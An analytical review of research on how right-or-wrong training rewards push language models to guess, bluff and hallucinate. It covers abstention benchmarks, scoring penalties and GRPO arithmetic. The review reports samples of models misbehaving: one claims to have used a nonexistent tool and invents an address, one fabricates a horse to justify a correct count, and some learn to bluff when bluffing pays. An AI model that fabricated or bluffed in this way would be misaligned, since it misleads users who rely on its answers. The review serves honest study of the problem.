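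It isn't proof, because a cure can work without touching the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of UMWP after the repair, against 30% before any of this training, so the added problems taught a new habit instead of just protecting an old one. They might have done the same for a model that had never lost any refusals. (On the blackboard problem, the repaired model rightly said that it didn't know. Its stated reason was that infinitely many lists fit, when only four do, and the reward paid for that chain in full.)

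The 1.5B model barely learned to refuse when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, but its average refusal rate reached about 0.9 at 30%. At 50%, its average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 0.49 to 0.43. It lost ten points on AMC 2023 at the 10% setting, which is odd given how little it had learned to refuse, but that test has only 40 questions.

Song and colleagues did not report needless refusals separately. They scored a refusal of a solvable problem as a wrong answer, so the drop on GSM8K from 0.90 to 0.85 could come from needless refusals, worse arithmetic or both. Since the models still scored 0.85, needless refusals on GSM8K can't exceed 15%. We have no such limit for factual questions, because the answerable test sets covered only mathematics and some physics. A model that replied "I don't know" to every question about the world would have scored 100% on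 SelfAware, and the results would not have revealed the problem. Song and colleagues think that their models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. That may be right, but the near-perfect 0.99 could also mean that the models learned to refuse anything non-mathematical.

Later studies provide some of this information. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which describes a model with 3 billion parameters trained to abstain on unanswerable questions, reports a modest increase in false refusals and higher accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on questions with missing premises did not harm performance on hard mathematics. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 86.4% to 86.9% for a Qwen3 model and from 76.7% to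 77.8% for a DeepSeek model. However, this measure can miss needless refusals, because a model that declined to answer in three of its eight attempts could still solve the problem in another.

The learned caution may also depend on instructions in the prompt. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer. Without that instruction in the test prompts, accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero. Song and colleagues also trained their models with such an instruction, which ordinary users rarely include. Difficulty seems to matter too. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), reinforcement learning improved abstention on the easier of two sets of questions about time and made it worse on the harder one.

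### Changing only the payoff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, varied the reward. In one of their tasks, a model reads a Python function and must call it correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the function fails, which a program checks. The reward is b for answering "correct", which is not checked, and r for answering "buggy" with an input that makes the function fail. On a buggy function, a false "correct" therefore always gets b, while an honest attempt gets r only if it finds a failing input. Before training, this happens with probability p, so the average reward for an honest attempt is pr.

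The simple prediction is that the model stays honest if pr is greater than b and learns to bluff otherwise. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven combinations of model and task, with models of up to about 4 billion parameters. Every run with pr/b above 1 ended with the model giving the honest verdict in more than 20% of cases. Runs with pr/b below 1 usually ended at 20% or less, though some just below 1 recovered because the model's honest attempts improved quickly enough during training.

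In one of the seven, researchers rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for saying "I don't know" instead of bluffing. They trained it on GSM8K problems, with a reward of b for "I don't know" and r for a correct answer. Before training, the model was right 70% of the time when it answered. If r is 1, the model should therefore keep answering when b is below about 0.7 and stop when b is higher. The researchers got both outcomes from the same starting model by changing the rewards.

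They also trained models on logic puzzles that ask whether a statement follows from a set of rules, rewarding only verdicts with valid proofs. These models stayed 90% to 99.5% honest throughout training, so reinforcement learning does not have to make a model bluff.

These rewards are artificial. Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unverified claims, while the usual mathematics reward gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know".

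### Inventing tools that aren't there

Payoffs explain a lot, but Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Trap*, think the chain of thought matters too. They study tool use, in which a model calls an outside program, such as a search engine or calculator, and uses the result.

Their benchmark has two tests, each with 296 queries. In the missing-tool test, the user asks the model to use a named tool, but the model has none. In the distractor-tool test, it has one irrelevant tool, perhaps a calculator for a question about the weather. No query is solvable, so the model should say it lacks the right tool. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was asked to look up a restaurant called Blue Elephant with a tool that didn't exist, it said it had used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

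Yin and colleagues then gave the model reasoning training, using GRPO on SynTool, a set of synthetic tasks that require tools, and tested a checkpoint every 100 steps. The model made up tools more often in both tests as it got better at the tasks. It might only have learned to call tools at every opportunity, so they did another training run on GSM8K, which involves no tools. The rate of made-up tools again rose in both tests along with accuracy.

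To separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning, one experiment trained the model on SynTool in two ways, with the same data, reward and settings. One version called tools directly, and the other had to write out its reasoning first.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Invented tools, missing-tool test | Failures, distractor-tool test | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
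| After RL without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| After RL with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Written reasoning may not explain the whole gap between 41.4% and 90.2%, because the model trained with it also learned the task much better. Its reward rose by 0.23, against 0.06 for the version without reasoning. Training probably had a larger effect on readiness to call tools in the run that learned more. For each 0.01 of reward gained, the missing-tool rate rose by about 1.1 points without reasoning and 2.4 points with it. By this measure, written reasoning roughly doubles the increase rather than multiplying it by eight. This correction is rough, since there is no reason to expect the rate to rise in proportion to reward. A fairer comparison would use the checkpoint at which the reasoning run had also reached a reward of 0.28.

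The ablation also can't tell us whether the harm comes from training with a chain of thought or from writing one at test time. Yin and colleagues' results for Qwen3 help here, because a user can switch its reasoning on and off without changing the model:

| Model | Missing tool, reasoning off → on | Distractor tool, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

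The rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is four more responses out of 296 queries. If we treat the runs as independent, only the 8B model's rise in the distractor-tool test is clearly larger than chance would explain, and in that test Yin and colleagues gave reasoning and non-reasoning models differently worded system prompts. Writing out steps at test time therefore seems to explain little of the jump to 90.2%.

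A general decline in following instructions doesn't explain the increase either. After the SynTool training with reasoning, the model's instruction-following score fell only from 62.4 to 59.8, while its score on a separate tool-calling benchmark rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

In their abstract in the 2026 conference proceedings, Yin and colleagues wrote that they had demonstrated "a causal relationship" between reasoning and invented tools. The paper's current version calls reasoning the factor "most closely associated" with the increase. This is a better description, because the checkpoints show that this training run made the model worse but not that the reasoning in it was responsible. SynTool also always provided the tools needed for each task, as Song and colleagues' standard training set did, so the model was never rewarded for saying that one was missing.

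Attempts to fix the problem after training went badly. Instructing the model to use only tools provided in the prompt lowered the missing-tool rate from 90.2% to just 87.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, lowered it to 55.8% and the distractor-tool rate to 71.4%, but also reduced the task reward from 0.45 to 0.34. Yin and colleagues conclude that less hallucination unavoidably means less ability. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested only two methods on one model and didn't try the obvious alternative of including tasks with missing tools in the reinforcement learning itself. Song and colleagues did the equivalent for mathematics, and their 7B and 8B models lost between two and five points on GSM8K.

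### Isolating the RLVR stage in a larger model

Both of those studies used small models and narrow training. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some are about things nobody knows, some rest on a false premise, and many leave out a necessary fact. For example, an owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kg without mentioning the dog's weight. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

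The widely noticed finding that reasoning fine-tuning lowers recall by 24 points on average rests on two models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1-32B. Both learned to reason by imitating written chains of thought, with no reinforcement learning of their own. We have to look at Tülu 3 for evidence about RLVR, because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

| Change | Recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
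|---|---|---|
| RLVR stage of Tülu 3 8B | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.74 → 0.75 |
| RLVR stage of Tülu 3 70B | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.79 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 0.66 → 0.46 | 0.78 → 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-32B to s1.1-32B | 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.75 → 0.80 |

RLVR lowered abstention recall by one or two points, after the preference training just before it had raised recall by ten points at both model sizes. Kirichenko and colleagues write that RLVR degrades abstention, but the loss is too small to call a degradation. The model that judged the answers also disagreed with human annotators 12% of the time, so I would call the 70B result close to null.

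We can't infer much from this null result about the long reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models, because Tülu's RLVR stage changed the model so little. It moved average accuracy by a point at most, and only half of its prompts were mathematics.

The much larger drops after imitation are harder to explain. Perhaps the chains these models copied nearly always ended in a definite answer, which would discourage declining just as a reward that gives no credit for it does. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the models often expressed doubt in their chains and then gave a definite answer anyway. When s1.1 was allowed to reason for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention on mathematics stayed flat or got worse. OpenAI's o1 did not follow this pattern. On science questions with the context removed, its abstention recall was 0.63 at low reasoning effort, 0.78 at medium and 0.60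 at high. Its overall recall was 0.66, only slightly below GPT-4o's 0.69.

A system prompt that described when to abstain helped both kinds of model, with little increase in needless abstention. This result is more encouraging than the one Yin and colleagues got from their one-line prohibition. It suggests that models often keep the ability to decline after reasoning training, even when they no longer use it by default.

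### Rewarding correct facts

A model can decline to answer less often without knowing less. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether training with an outcome reward damages a model's recall of facts, and both found that recall improved.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained models on factual questions with an outcome reward and told them to answer without a chain of thought. They removed test questions that asked about the same fact as any training question. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Llama-3.1-8B went from 30.2% to 46.4% correct. The gain held at larger sizes, with Qwen2.5-72B going from 34.6% to 49.6%. The models probably learned few new facts, since the untrained model could usually produce the same correct answers within 256 attempts. Training made the model more likely to give those answers on the first attempt.

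Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, kept the chain of thought when they trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model, on TriviaQA. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on TriviaQA and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which it had not trained on. Fine-tuning the same model on its own successful chains raised its TriviaQA accuracy only to 63.8%. The chains hardly changed, and Ma and Hewitt remark that the trained model sometimes seems to "just guess more accurately after brief reasoning".

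Neither experiment helped much with the obscure facts in SimpleQA, where the models rarely produce a correct answer for the reward to reinforce. Both report accuracy but not how often the models declined to answer, so more guessing could in principle explain some of the gains. After training, Qwen2.5-72B answered at most 50.4% of the questions wrongly, so its errors could have increased only if it had declined more than 15% of the questions before training. That seems unlikely for a model instructed to give a short final answer.

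These results rule out the broad claim that outcome rewards make models worse at facts. They are consistent with Song and colleagues' results, because in each case the model got better at what was rewarded. Rewarding correct facts improved recall. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the reward was for solving solvable problems, and it did nothing to preserve the model's habit of spotting unsolvable ones.

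### From 7 billion parameters to the frontier

How much of this carries over to models like GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2? The sizes of the effects almost certainly don't. Yin and colleagues also ran their missing-tool test on released models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, comparing each reasoning version with its ordinary counterpart:

| Model family | Ordinary version | Reasoning version |
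|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% | 6.1% |
| DeepSeek-671B (V3 and R1) | 10.8% | 17.6% |
| Kimi-K2, 1 trillion parameters | 1.0% | 4.4% |

The reasoning version did worse every time, but in the three largest families the gap was only two to seven points. These are again comparisons of released models, with the usual confounds, but they suggest that a rise of 55 points, as in the SynTool run, is not typical of large models after full post-training.

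The direction of the effect is more likely to carry over. The lack of any reward for "I don't know" doesn't depend on model size, and leading developers probably run reinforcement learning for far longer than Song and colleagues did, which could make the effect larger. But developers can also reward abstention, for example by including unanswerable questions in training, and a 10% share of such questions was enough for the 7B and 8B models.

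So I expect plain outcome rewards to make a frontier model more likely to answer when it shouldn't, but I wouldn't put a number on the effect. A developer could measure it directly by comparing one large model's guess rates before and after its main reinforcement learning stage, and publish the results. The closest public equivalent is still Tülu 3 70B, which lost one point after a very light stage of training.

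## Why does a right-or-wrong score teach a model to guess?

A right-or-wrong score teaches a model to guess because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, while a guess is sometimes right. Kalai and colleagues based the best-known explanation of hallucination on this fact, in a September 2025 preprint that *Nature* published in April 2026 under the new title "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations". Their argument is mainly about benchmarks. It also applies to the rewards in RLVR when a model sometimes gets a question right, but hardly at all when it never does.

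### Where the false answers come from

The argument starts with pretraining, before the model receives any reward. Suppose 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once. Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model should then get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every document in its training data is true. The proof builds on Alan Turing's idea that the share of things that appear exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. When asked for a birthday that wasn't in its training data, a base model can only produce a plausible date.

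This floor applies to models whose probabilities match their training data, which next-token prediction encourages. A finished model's probabilities don't have to match. For example, a program that correctly answered a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never state a falsehood. Post-training could in principle teach a language model to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer, and the rest of the argument is about why it often doesn't.

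### A 10% chance beats a certain zero

Under the usual grading, a correct answer scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0. If a model has a 10% chance of being right, a guess scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1 on average, which is more than it would get for "I don't know". Over 1,000 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about 100 points and loses none for its roughly 900 false statements. Even blind guesses at birthdays, which have a 1 in 365 chance of being right, gain about 3 points per 1,000 questions.

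Kalai and colleagues generalize this. If a grader gives only 0 or 1, and gives 0 for abstaining, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever probability the model assigns to each possible answer. The result requires that some response can score 1, a condition that matters for reinforcement learning. On a question with no correct answer, guessing and abstaining both score 0.

Most benchmarks grade this way. The preprint examines ten influential ones and finds that nine grade answers strictly right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth is WildBench, in which a language model rates chat responses from 1 to 10, but its rubric may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a made-up claim. Language models also grade answers in three of the other nine. They sometimes mark a wrong guess as correct, which makes the expected score from guessing slightly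 higher than calculated above.

### Setting the penalty from a confidence target

The proposed remedy is to take points off for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L, then a model with probability p of being right should answer when

$$p - (1-p)L > 0, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, set L/(1 + L) equal to t and solve for L. The result is L = t/(1 − t). The table shows the average score from answering at three levels of confidence:

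| Target t | Penalty for a wrong answer | 10% sure | 60% sure | 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.1 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | −0.6 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

With a target of 0.75, a model that is 80% sure gains by answering and a model that is 60% sure should decline. The preprint gives the penalty at this target as 2, which is a misprint for 3. The difference matters to anyone who copies the number. A penalty of 2 puts the break-even point at 67%, so a model that is 70% sure would gain by answering even though its instructions tell it not to. (The preprint also has the ideal behaviour backwards in one sentence, where the model says "I don't know" when its confidence is above the target.)

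The later version of the rule gives credit for abstaining instead of taking points off for errors. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of how open models respond to stated scoring rules, compares the two wordings. In the later version, the model should abstain if its chance of being correct is below t, and an abstention scores t. When t is 0.75, a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0.75 and an error 0. These are the old scores of 1, 0 and −3 with 3 added and the result divided by 4, so the best decision is always the same under both versions.

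The published version also added experiments to the paper, which had been purely theoretical. OpenAI's code for them, *Reproducing the experiments*, runs all 4,326 SimpleQA questions on four frontier models with different instructions about abstaining.

Earlier versions of the American SAT and several Indian entrance exams have used negative marking. Kalai and colleagues say their version is new because it states the confidence target in every question's instructions and does so in mainstream benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, instead of in separate hallucination tests. When the penalty is hidden, a cautious model scores best if the penalty is harsh, and a bold model scores best if it is mild. Stating the target in the prompt allows one model to score best at every setting by answering exactly when its confidence exceeds the target, which they call behavioral calibration.

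On SimpleQA, a small penalty for wrong answers reverses the ranking of OpenAI's o4-mini and gpt-5-thinking-mini. Ordinary grading puts o4-mini ahead, by 24 points to 22, but it answered 75% of the questions wrong, compared with 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, the scores become −51 and −4. o4-mini keeps its lead only if the penalty is below about 0.04 points, which corresponds to a confidence target of about 4%. Neither model was told about such a penalty, so this only rescores answers given under different instructions.

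### Benchmarks and training rewards are different things

A benchmark score can affect guessing only through people's decisions, such as which version a company releases or which training methods its researchers keep, because the score does not itself change the model's weights. OpenAI's announcement of the preprint by Kalai and colleagues says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. An outcome reward, in contrast, affects the weights at every training step.

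The preprint proves its result for a test-taker and doesn't analyse any reinforcement learning algorithm. It also cites findings that preference-based training reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Santosh Vempala made a broader claim when he presented the work of Kalai and colleagues in December 2025, saying that post-training penalizes "I don't know" as heavily as errors.

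Either claim could be true without the other. A company could train a model with a plain outcome reward and then choose among checkpoints using a score that penalizes errors. Or it could reward the model for abstaining during training, and the model could rank lower on accuracy leaderboards as a result.

The benchmark claim rests mainly on the survey of grading rules and the reasonable assumption that companies care about rankings. Nobody has changed the main leaderboards and watched what developers did. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis introduced an index that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1. Some leading models have since become much more willing to decline to answer. That fits the claim, but developers had other reasons to reduce false answers, such as user complaints.

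### Following a guess through GRPO

As the worked group in the first section showed, GRPO gives an abstention the same negative advantage as a wrong answer whenever another attempt at the question succeeds. That equal penalty alone wouldn't favour guessing. Training favours guessing because every successful attempt is an answer, so only answers can get a positive advantage.

Suppose a model attempts a question eight times. It says "I don't know" four times, answers wrongly three times and answers correctly once. The correct attempt has an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven have −0.38 each. The four attempts that gave an answer therefore average +0.38, compared with −0.38 for the four abstentions. Training makes answering more likely and abstaining less likely, even though three of the four answers were wrong.

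The size of the push depends on how often the model succeeds. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026), a paper on improving GRPO, derives the advantage of every zero-scored attempt as

$$A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}}$$

where p̂ is the share of attempts that were correct. If seven attempts out of eight are right and the last is "I don't know", that abstention gets −2.65. So an individual abstention loses most on questions that the model nearly always gets right, where declining would be a mistake anyway.

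If every attempt fails, there is no push at all, as *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) points out, so a group of seven wrong answers and one "I don't know" teaches the model nothing. How often this happens depends on the odds of a lucky guess. With seven guesses and one abstention, all eight attempts fail:

- 13% of the time for blind guesses among four options;
- 48% of the time for guesses with a 10% chance;
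- 98% of the time for blind guesses at a birthday.

Guessing a birthday is the standard example in the argument about benchmarks, but it is a poor example for RLVR, which would penalize abstaining in only about 2 out of 100 groups of sampled answers. Multiple-choice training questions are much more dangerous, because a guess would often be rewarded even when the model has no relevant knowledge.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, notes that as a model improves, it can learn from a narrower range of questions, because it comes to answer easy questions correctly on every attempt and still fails every attempt at the hardest. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes giving every correct attempt +1 and every other attempt −1, even in groups where all attempts fail. Abstaining on a hopeless question would then score −1, the same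 as a wrong answer, so the score would still not favor either one.

Training can also penalize only the responses the model produces. If the model doesn't say "I don't know" in any of the eight attempts, no abstention receives a negative advantage, and the model can become less willing to abstain only indirectly, because training reinforces answers in general. This is probably the usual situation in mathematics training, where nearly every problem has an answer and prompts rarely give the model the option to decline.

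This argument explains false facts only if the habit of always answering carries over from mathematics to questions about people, places and dates. Rewarding the right answer to an algebra problem reinforces both the method and the act of answering, but only the act of answering applies to a question about a birthday the model doesn't know. The habit did carry over in Song and colleagues' *Hallucination Tax* experiments, where small models trained on mathematics alone also refused fewer unanswerable factual questions. The scoring arithmetic doesn't guarantee this, since a model could learn to answer every mathematics problem and still decline questions about obscure people.

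A penalty changes the arithmetic considerably. Here is the same group of eight attempts, scored the ordinary way and then with the 0.75 target:

| Attempts | Advantage, ordinary score | Advantage, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 correct answer | +2.65 | +1.26 |
| 3 wrong answers | −0.38 each | −1.26 each |
| 4 abstentions | −0.38 each | +0.63 each |
| Average of the 4 answers | +0.38 | −0.63 |

The model was right in only one of the four attempts it answered, well short of 75%, and training now moves it towards declining to answer. Groups with no correct answer also provide a training signal. In a group with seven wrong answers and one "I don't know", the abstention's advantage rises from 0 to +2.65. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in these groups a tiny penalty has the same effect as a large one.

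However, the correct answer receives less than half as much credit as before. *TIAR* (2026), which trains models to abstain with GRPO, describes a related side effect. Raising the reward for abstaining raises the group's mean reward, which lowers the advantage of correct attempts. In its experiments, a reward for abstaining that increased with question difficulty lowered accuracy by 0.76% and improved the abstention score by only 0.15%, compared with a fixed reward of 0.

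### Would different scoring be enough?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, accept that right-or-wrong scoring teaches models to guess, but argue that hallucination is mathematically inevitable. Their proof lists all possible models and constructs a set of true answers that differs from each model's output on at least one question. The proof counts any output that doesn't match the true answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also say, but not that a model must state falsehoods instead of declining to answer.

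Mohsin and colleagues also propose a form of partial credit, which shows how easily a scoring rule can go wrong. A model that abstains with confidence p would earn 1 − λ(1 − p), where λ is above 0 and at most 1. If λ is 0.5 and the model is 90% sure, abstaining earns 0.95 and answering earns 0.9 on average. If it is 10% sure, abstaining earns 0.55 and answering earns 0.1 on average. For any λ below 1, a model scores better by declining every question it isn't certain about. If the model reports its own confidence, it could also get full marks by claiming to be 100% sure and declining to answer.

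A more practical objection is that people won't want a model that often declines to answer. In a *Science* report reposted on Slashdot under the title *AI hallucinates because it's trained to fake answers it doesn't know*, Wei Xing, an AI researcher at the University of Sheffield, says, "Fixing hallucinations would kill the product." According to Science Norway's *Why does AI keep making things up that aren't true?*, Xing has also argued that models might begin about a third of their responses with "I don't know". In the same article, the researcher Erik Velldal replies that people want clear answers, but not wrong ones. He also warns that models can become too cautious.

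How often a model declines would depend on the target and the questions, so it wouldn't always be a third of the time. Anyone who wants ordinary guessing can get it with a target of 0. Google has also released Gemini 4 Argon, which rarely guesses, so at least one leading developer thinks such a model can sell. Xing could still be right that a company competing for users will choose a low target.

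The more serious doubt is whether models respond to a stated penalty. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 frontier models an "I don't know" option and told them they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At 100 points, answering raises a model's expected score only if it is more than 99% confident. The warnings did little to make the models decline. Models that have learned to answer under one scoring rule evidently keep answering when a prompt describes another.

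Even when a model abstains more, it may not be calculating the expected score. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) added the 90% target to engineering problems, some of them impossible, and cautions that the added text also reminds the model that it can decline. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* addresses this by comparing rules that are mathematically identical but worded differently, including one that mentions no points and only asks for more than 75% certainty. A model that calculated the expected score would behave the same way under all of them. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) asks for a numerical confidence with each answer, so the model's decision to answer can be checked against its stated confidence. A model that reports 60% and still answers under a penalty of 3 has failed to use either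 the penalty or its own estimate.

Other evidence suggests that models do use some internal sense of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) had models answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions again with the option to abstain. It estimated the confidence at which a model was equally likely to answer or abstain, adjusting for question difficulty, and concluded that confidence does drive the choice. This is compatible with the penalty-blind result, because a model can have a confidence threshold, acquired in training, that a sentence in the prompt barely changes.

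Kalai and colleagues wrote that existing models "may or may not exhibit behavioral calibration" and proposed measuring it, so a poor result today is a reason to train for it. Developers would have to add the penalty to the training reward, and the model would still need a usable estimate of its chance of being right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which trains a model with a rescaled version of the same rule, notes that the rule provides an incentive but not that estimate. A model that assigns 90% confidence to every answer but is right half the time would answer every question at a target of 0.75, and lose an average of one point per question.

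## Does rewarding correct answers also reward bad reasoning?

An outcome reward credits every step of a chain of thought that ends in the right answer, including any mistaken steps. It still usually favours sound reasoning, because sound chains reach the right answer more often than flawed ones. But when a flawed chain happens to reach the right answer, rewarding it can teach the model to write something false.

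*ContextRL* (Lu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from training a model on questions about pictures. Asked how many horses a picture showed, the model correctly answered four. But it had missed a pale pony on the far left, and reached four only by inventing a pink horse, which it described as partly hidden by a fence in the lower right corner. An ordinary checker would give the answer full reward, and training would make the model slightly more likely to describe horses that aren't there.

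The reverse happens too. If a chain is sound until a slip in the last line, all its good steps lose credit.

### Why training usually favours sound chains

Suppose a model attempts a question 100 times. Forty of its chains of thought are sound, and 90% of those end in the right answer. The other sixty contain an error, and 25% of those still end in the right answer. That makes 51 correct answers, 36 from sound chains and 15 from flawed ones, so the average reward is 0.51. If we treat the 100 attempts as one GRPO group, each correct attempt gets an advantage of +0.98 and each wrong one gets −1.02.

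Each of the 15 lucky chains, which reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, gets the same reward as each of the 36 sound chains that answer correctly. The other 45 flawed chains are penalized, so flawed chains average −0.52 while sound chains average +0.78. Training therefore makes sound chains more common. If their share of all chains rose from 40% to 80% and nothing else changed, lucky chains would fall from 29% of the correct answers to about 6%.

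Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove the general version. Let s be the share of sound chains, α their success rate, β the success rate of flawed chains and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

$$A_{\text{sound}} = \frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{flawed}} = -\frac{s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

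Sound chains gain whenever α is greater than β. The theorem assumes this, on the grounds that pretraining gives models strong logical habits.

"Flawed" reasoning covers many habits, and the same arithmetic applies to each separately. Training reinforces a habit if it succeeds more often than the model's average attempt at that question, and weakens it if it succeeds less often. If the model gets a hard question right 9% of the time, training will reinforce a sloppy method that works 25% of the time. Once the model's average passes 25%, training will start to weaken that method. Wen and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer responses: if long chains succeed more often than short ones, training reinforces length, whether or not the extra steps are any good.

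Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, sorted questions by how often a model answered them correctly and found that lucky chains were most common where accuracy was low. They regard lucky chains as "stepping stones" that speed up learning at first but hold it back later.

### Where the average fails

The next table changes one thing at a time. Sound chains make up 40% of the attempts in every row except the third, which has none.

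| Situation | Sound chains succeed | Flawed chains succeed | Lucky share of correct answers | Average advantage, sound | Average advantage, flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90% | 25% | 29% | +0.78 | −0.52 |
| Only two possible answers | 90% | 50% | 45% | +0.51 | −0.34 |
| No sound chain in the group | – | 25% | 100% | – | 0 |
| Shortcut beats careful work | 90% | 95% | 61% | −0.12 | +0.08 |

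With two possible answers, bad reasoning is right half the time by chance. Training still favours sound chains, but the gap between the average advantages of sound and flawed chains shrinks by about a third, and nearly half of the rewarded chains contain an error. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on training a medical reasoning model, notes that the model could pick the correct letter on a multiple-choice question through an illogical or factually wrong chain.

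On hard questions, groups often contain no sound chain. If 5% of a model's chains are sound, two thirds of groups of eight will have none. Suppose two of the eight flawed chains reach the right answer. Each receives an advantage of +1.73 and the other six receive negative advantages. The advantages add up to zero, so training favors some flawed chains over others without rewarding flawed chains as a whole. If the two succeeded by pure chance, the same mistakes will appear just as often in failed attempts, and the effects will cancel out over many groups. But if a mistake tends to produce the right answer, it will become more common.

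*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to grade the reasoning in responses with correct answers. The grades were lowest for questions that the model being trained had rarely solved before training, and on the examples it failed to learn, they stayed low throughout training. One response began with a correct analysis, made serious mistakes while listing the cases, and still got the right answer.

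Rewarding correct answers makes a model's reasoning worse when a shortcut is right more often than careful work. Suppose the answer to 95% of a set of true-or-false questions is "true". If careful reasoning is right 90% of the time, always answering "true" scores higher, and the outcome reward will slowly train the model to stop checking. Wen and colleagues concede that their assumption can fail in this way and that training could then reinforce incorrect chains. They suggest human feedback or examples from a better model as remedies.

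### How common lucky chains are

Estimates range from almost none to nearly half of all correct answers, depending mostly on the task. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared two tasks. One was MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, on which they call mismatches between answer and reasoning "extremely low" for every model. In the other, a model read two responses to the same prompt, criticised both and said which was better, and human preferences served as the answer key. There, the share of correct verdicts with a flawed critique was:

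- 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro;
- 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet;
- 44% for a 7-billion-parameter open model built for judging.

They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains are sound and lead to the right answer 90% of the time, and the rest are flawed. If a flawed chain has a 50% chance of reaching the right answer, 27% of the correct answers come from flawed chains. If it has a 1% chance, fewer than 1% do. The explanation is convincing, but the two tasks also used different tests. For the critiques, Gemini measured how well a model's main points overlapped with a human critique, so a valid point that the human had not made could count as a flaw. This method was right on 92% of 49 cases with hand-checked labels, so its errors seem too rare to account for the whole difference.

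The number of possible answers can't be the only factor, because Ding and colleagues found many lucky chains in mathematics too. They tested three models on DAPO-Math, a training set whose answers are whole numbers, and 20% to 40% of the correct attempts had flawed reasoning. Difficulty probably explains some of this. If only 5% of chains are sound, flawed chains need to reach the correct answer only about 2% of the time to make up 30% of the correct answers. The percentage also depends on what counts as a flaw. Ding and colleagues used the model Qwen3-32B as the judge and counted guesses and skipped steps as flaws. They found that many other judge models also marked trivial things as flaws, such as an unsimplified fraction.

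Lu and colleagues counted how often responses reached the right answer through bad reasoning during a full round of training on pictures and visual mathematics. Out of about 230,000 responses, 8.9% had the right answer but reasoning that two judge models rejected. These were roughly 15% of the responses with the right answer. People then read the reasoning in 1,000 of them and confirmed an error or invention in 95.8%.

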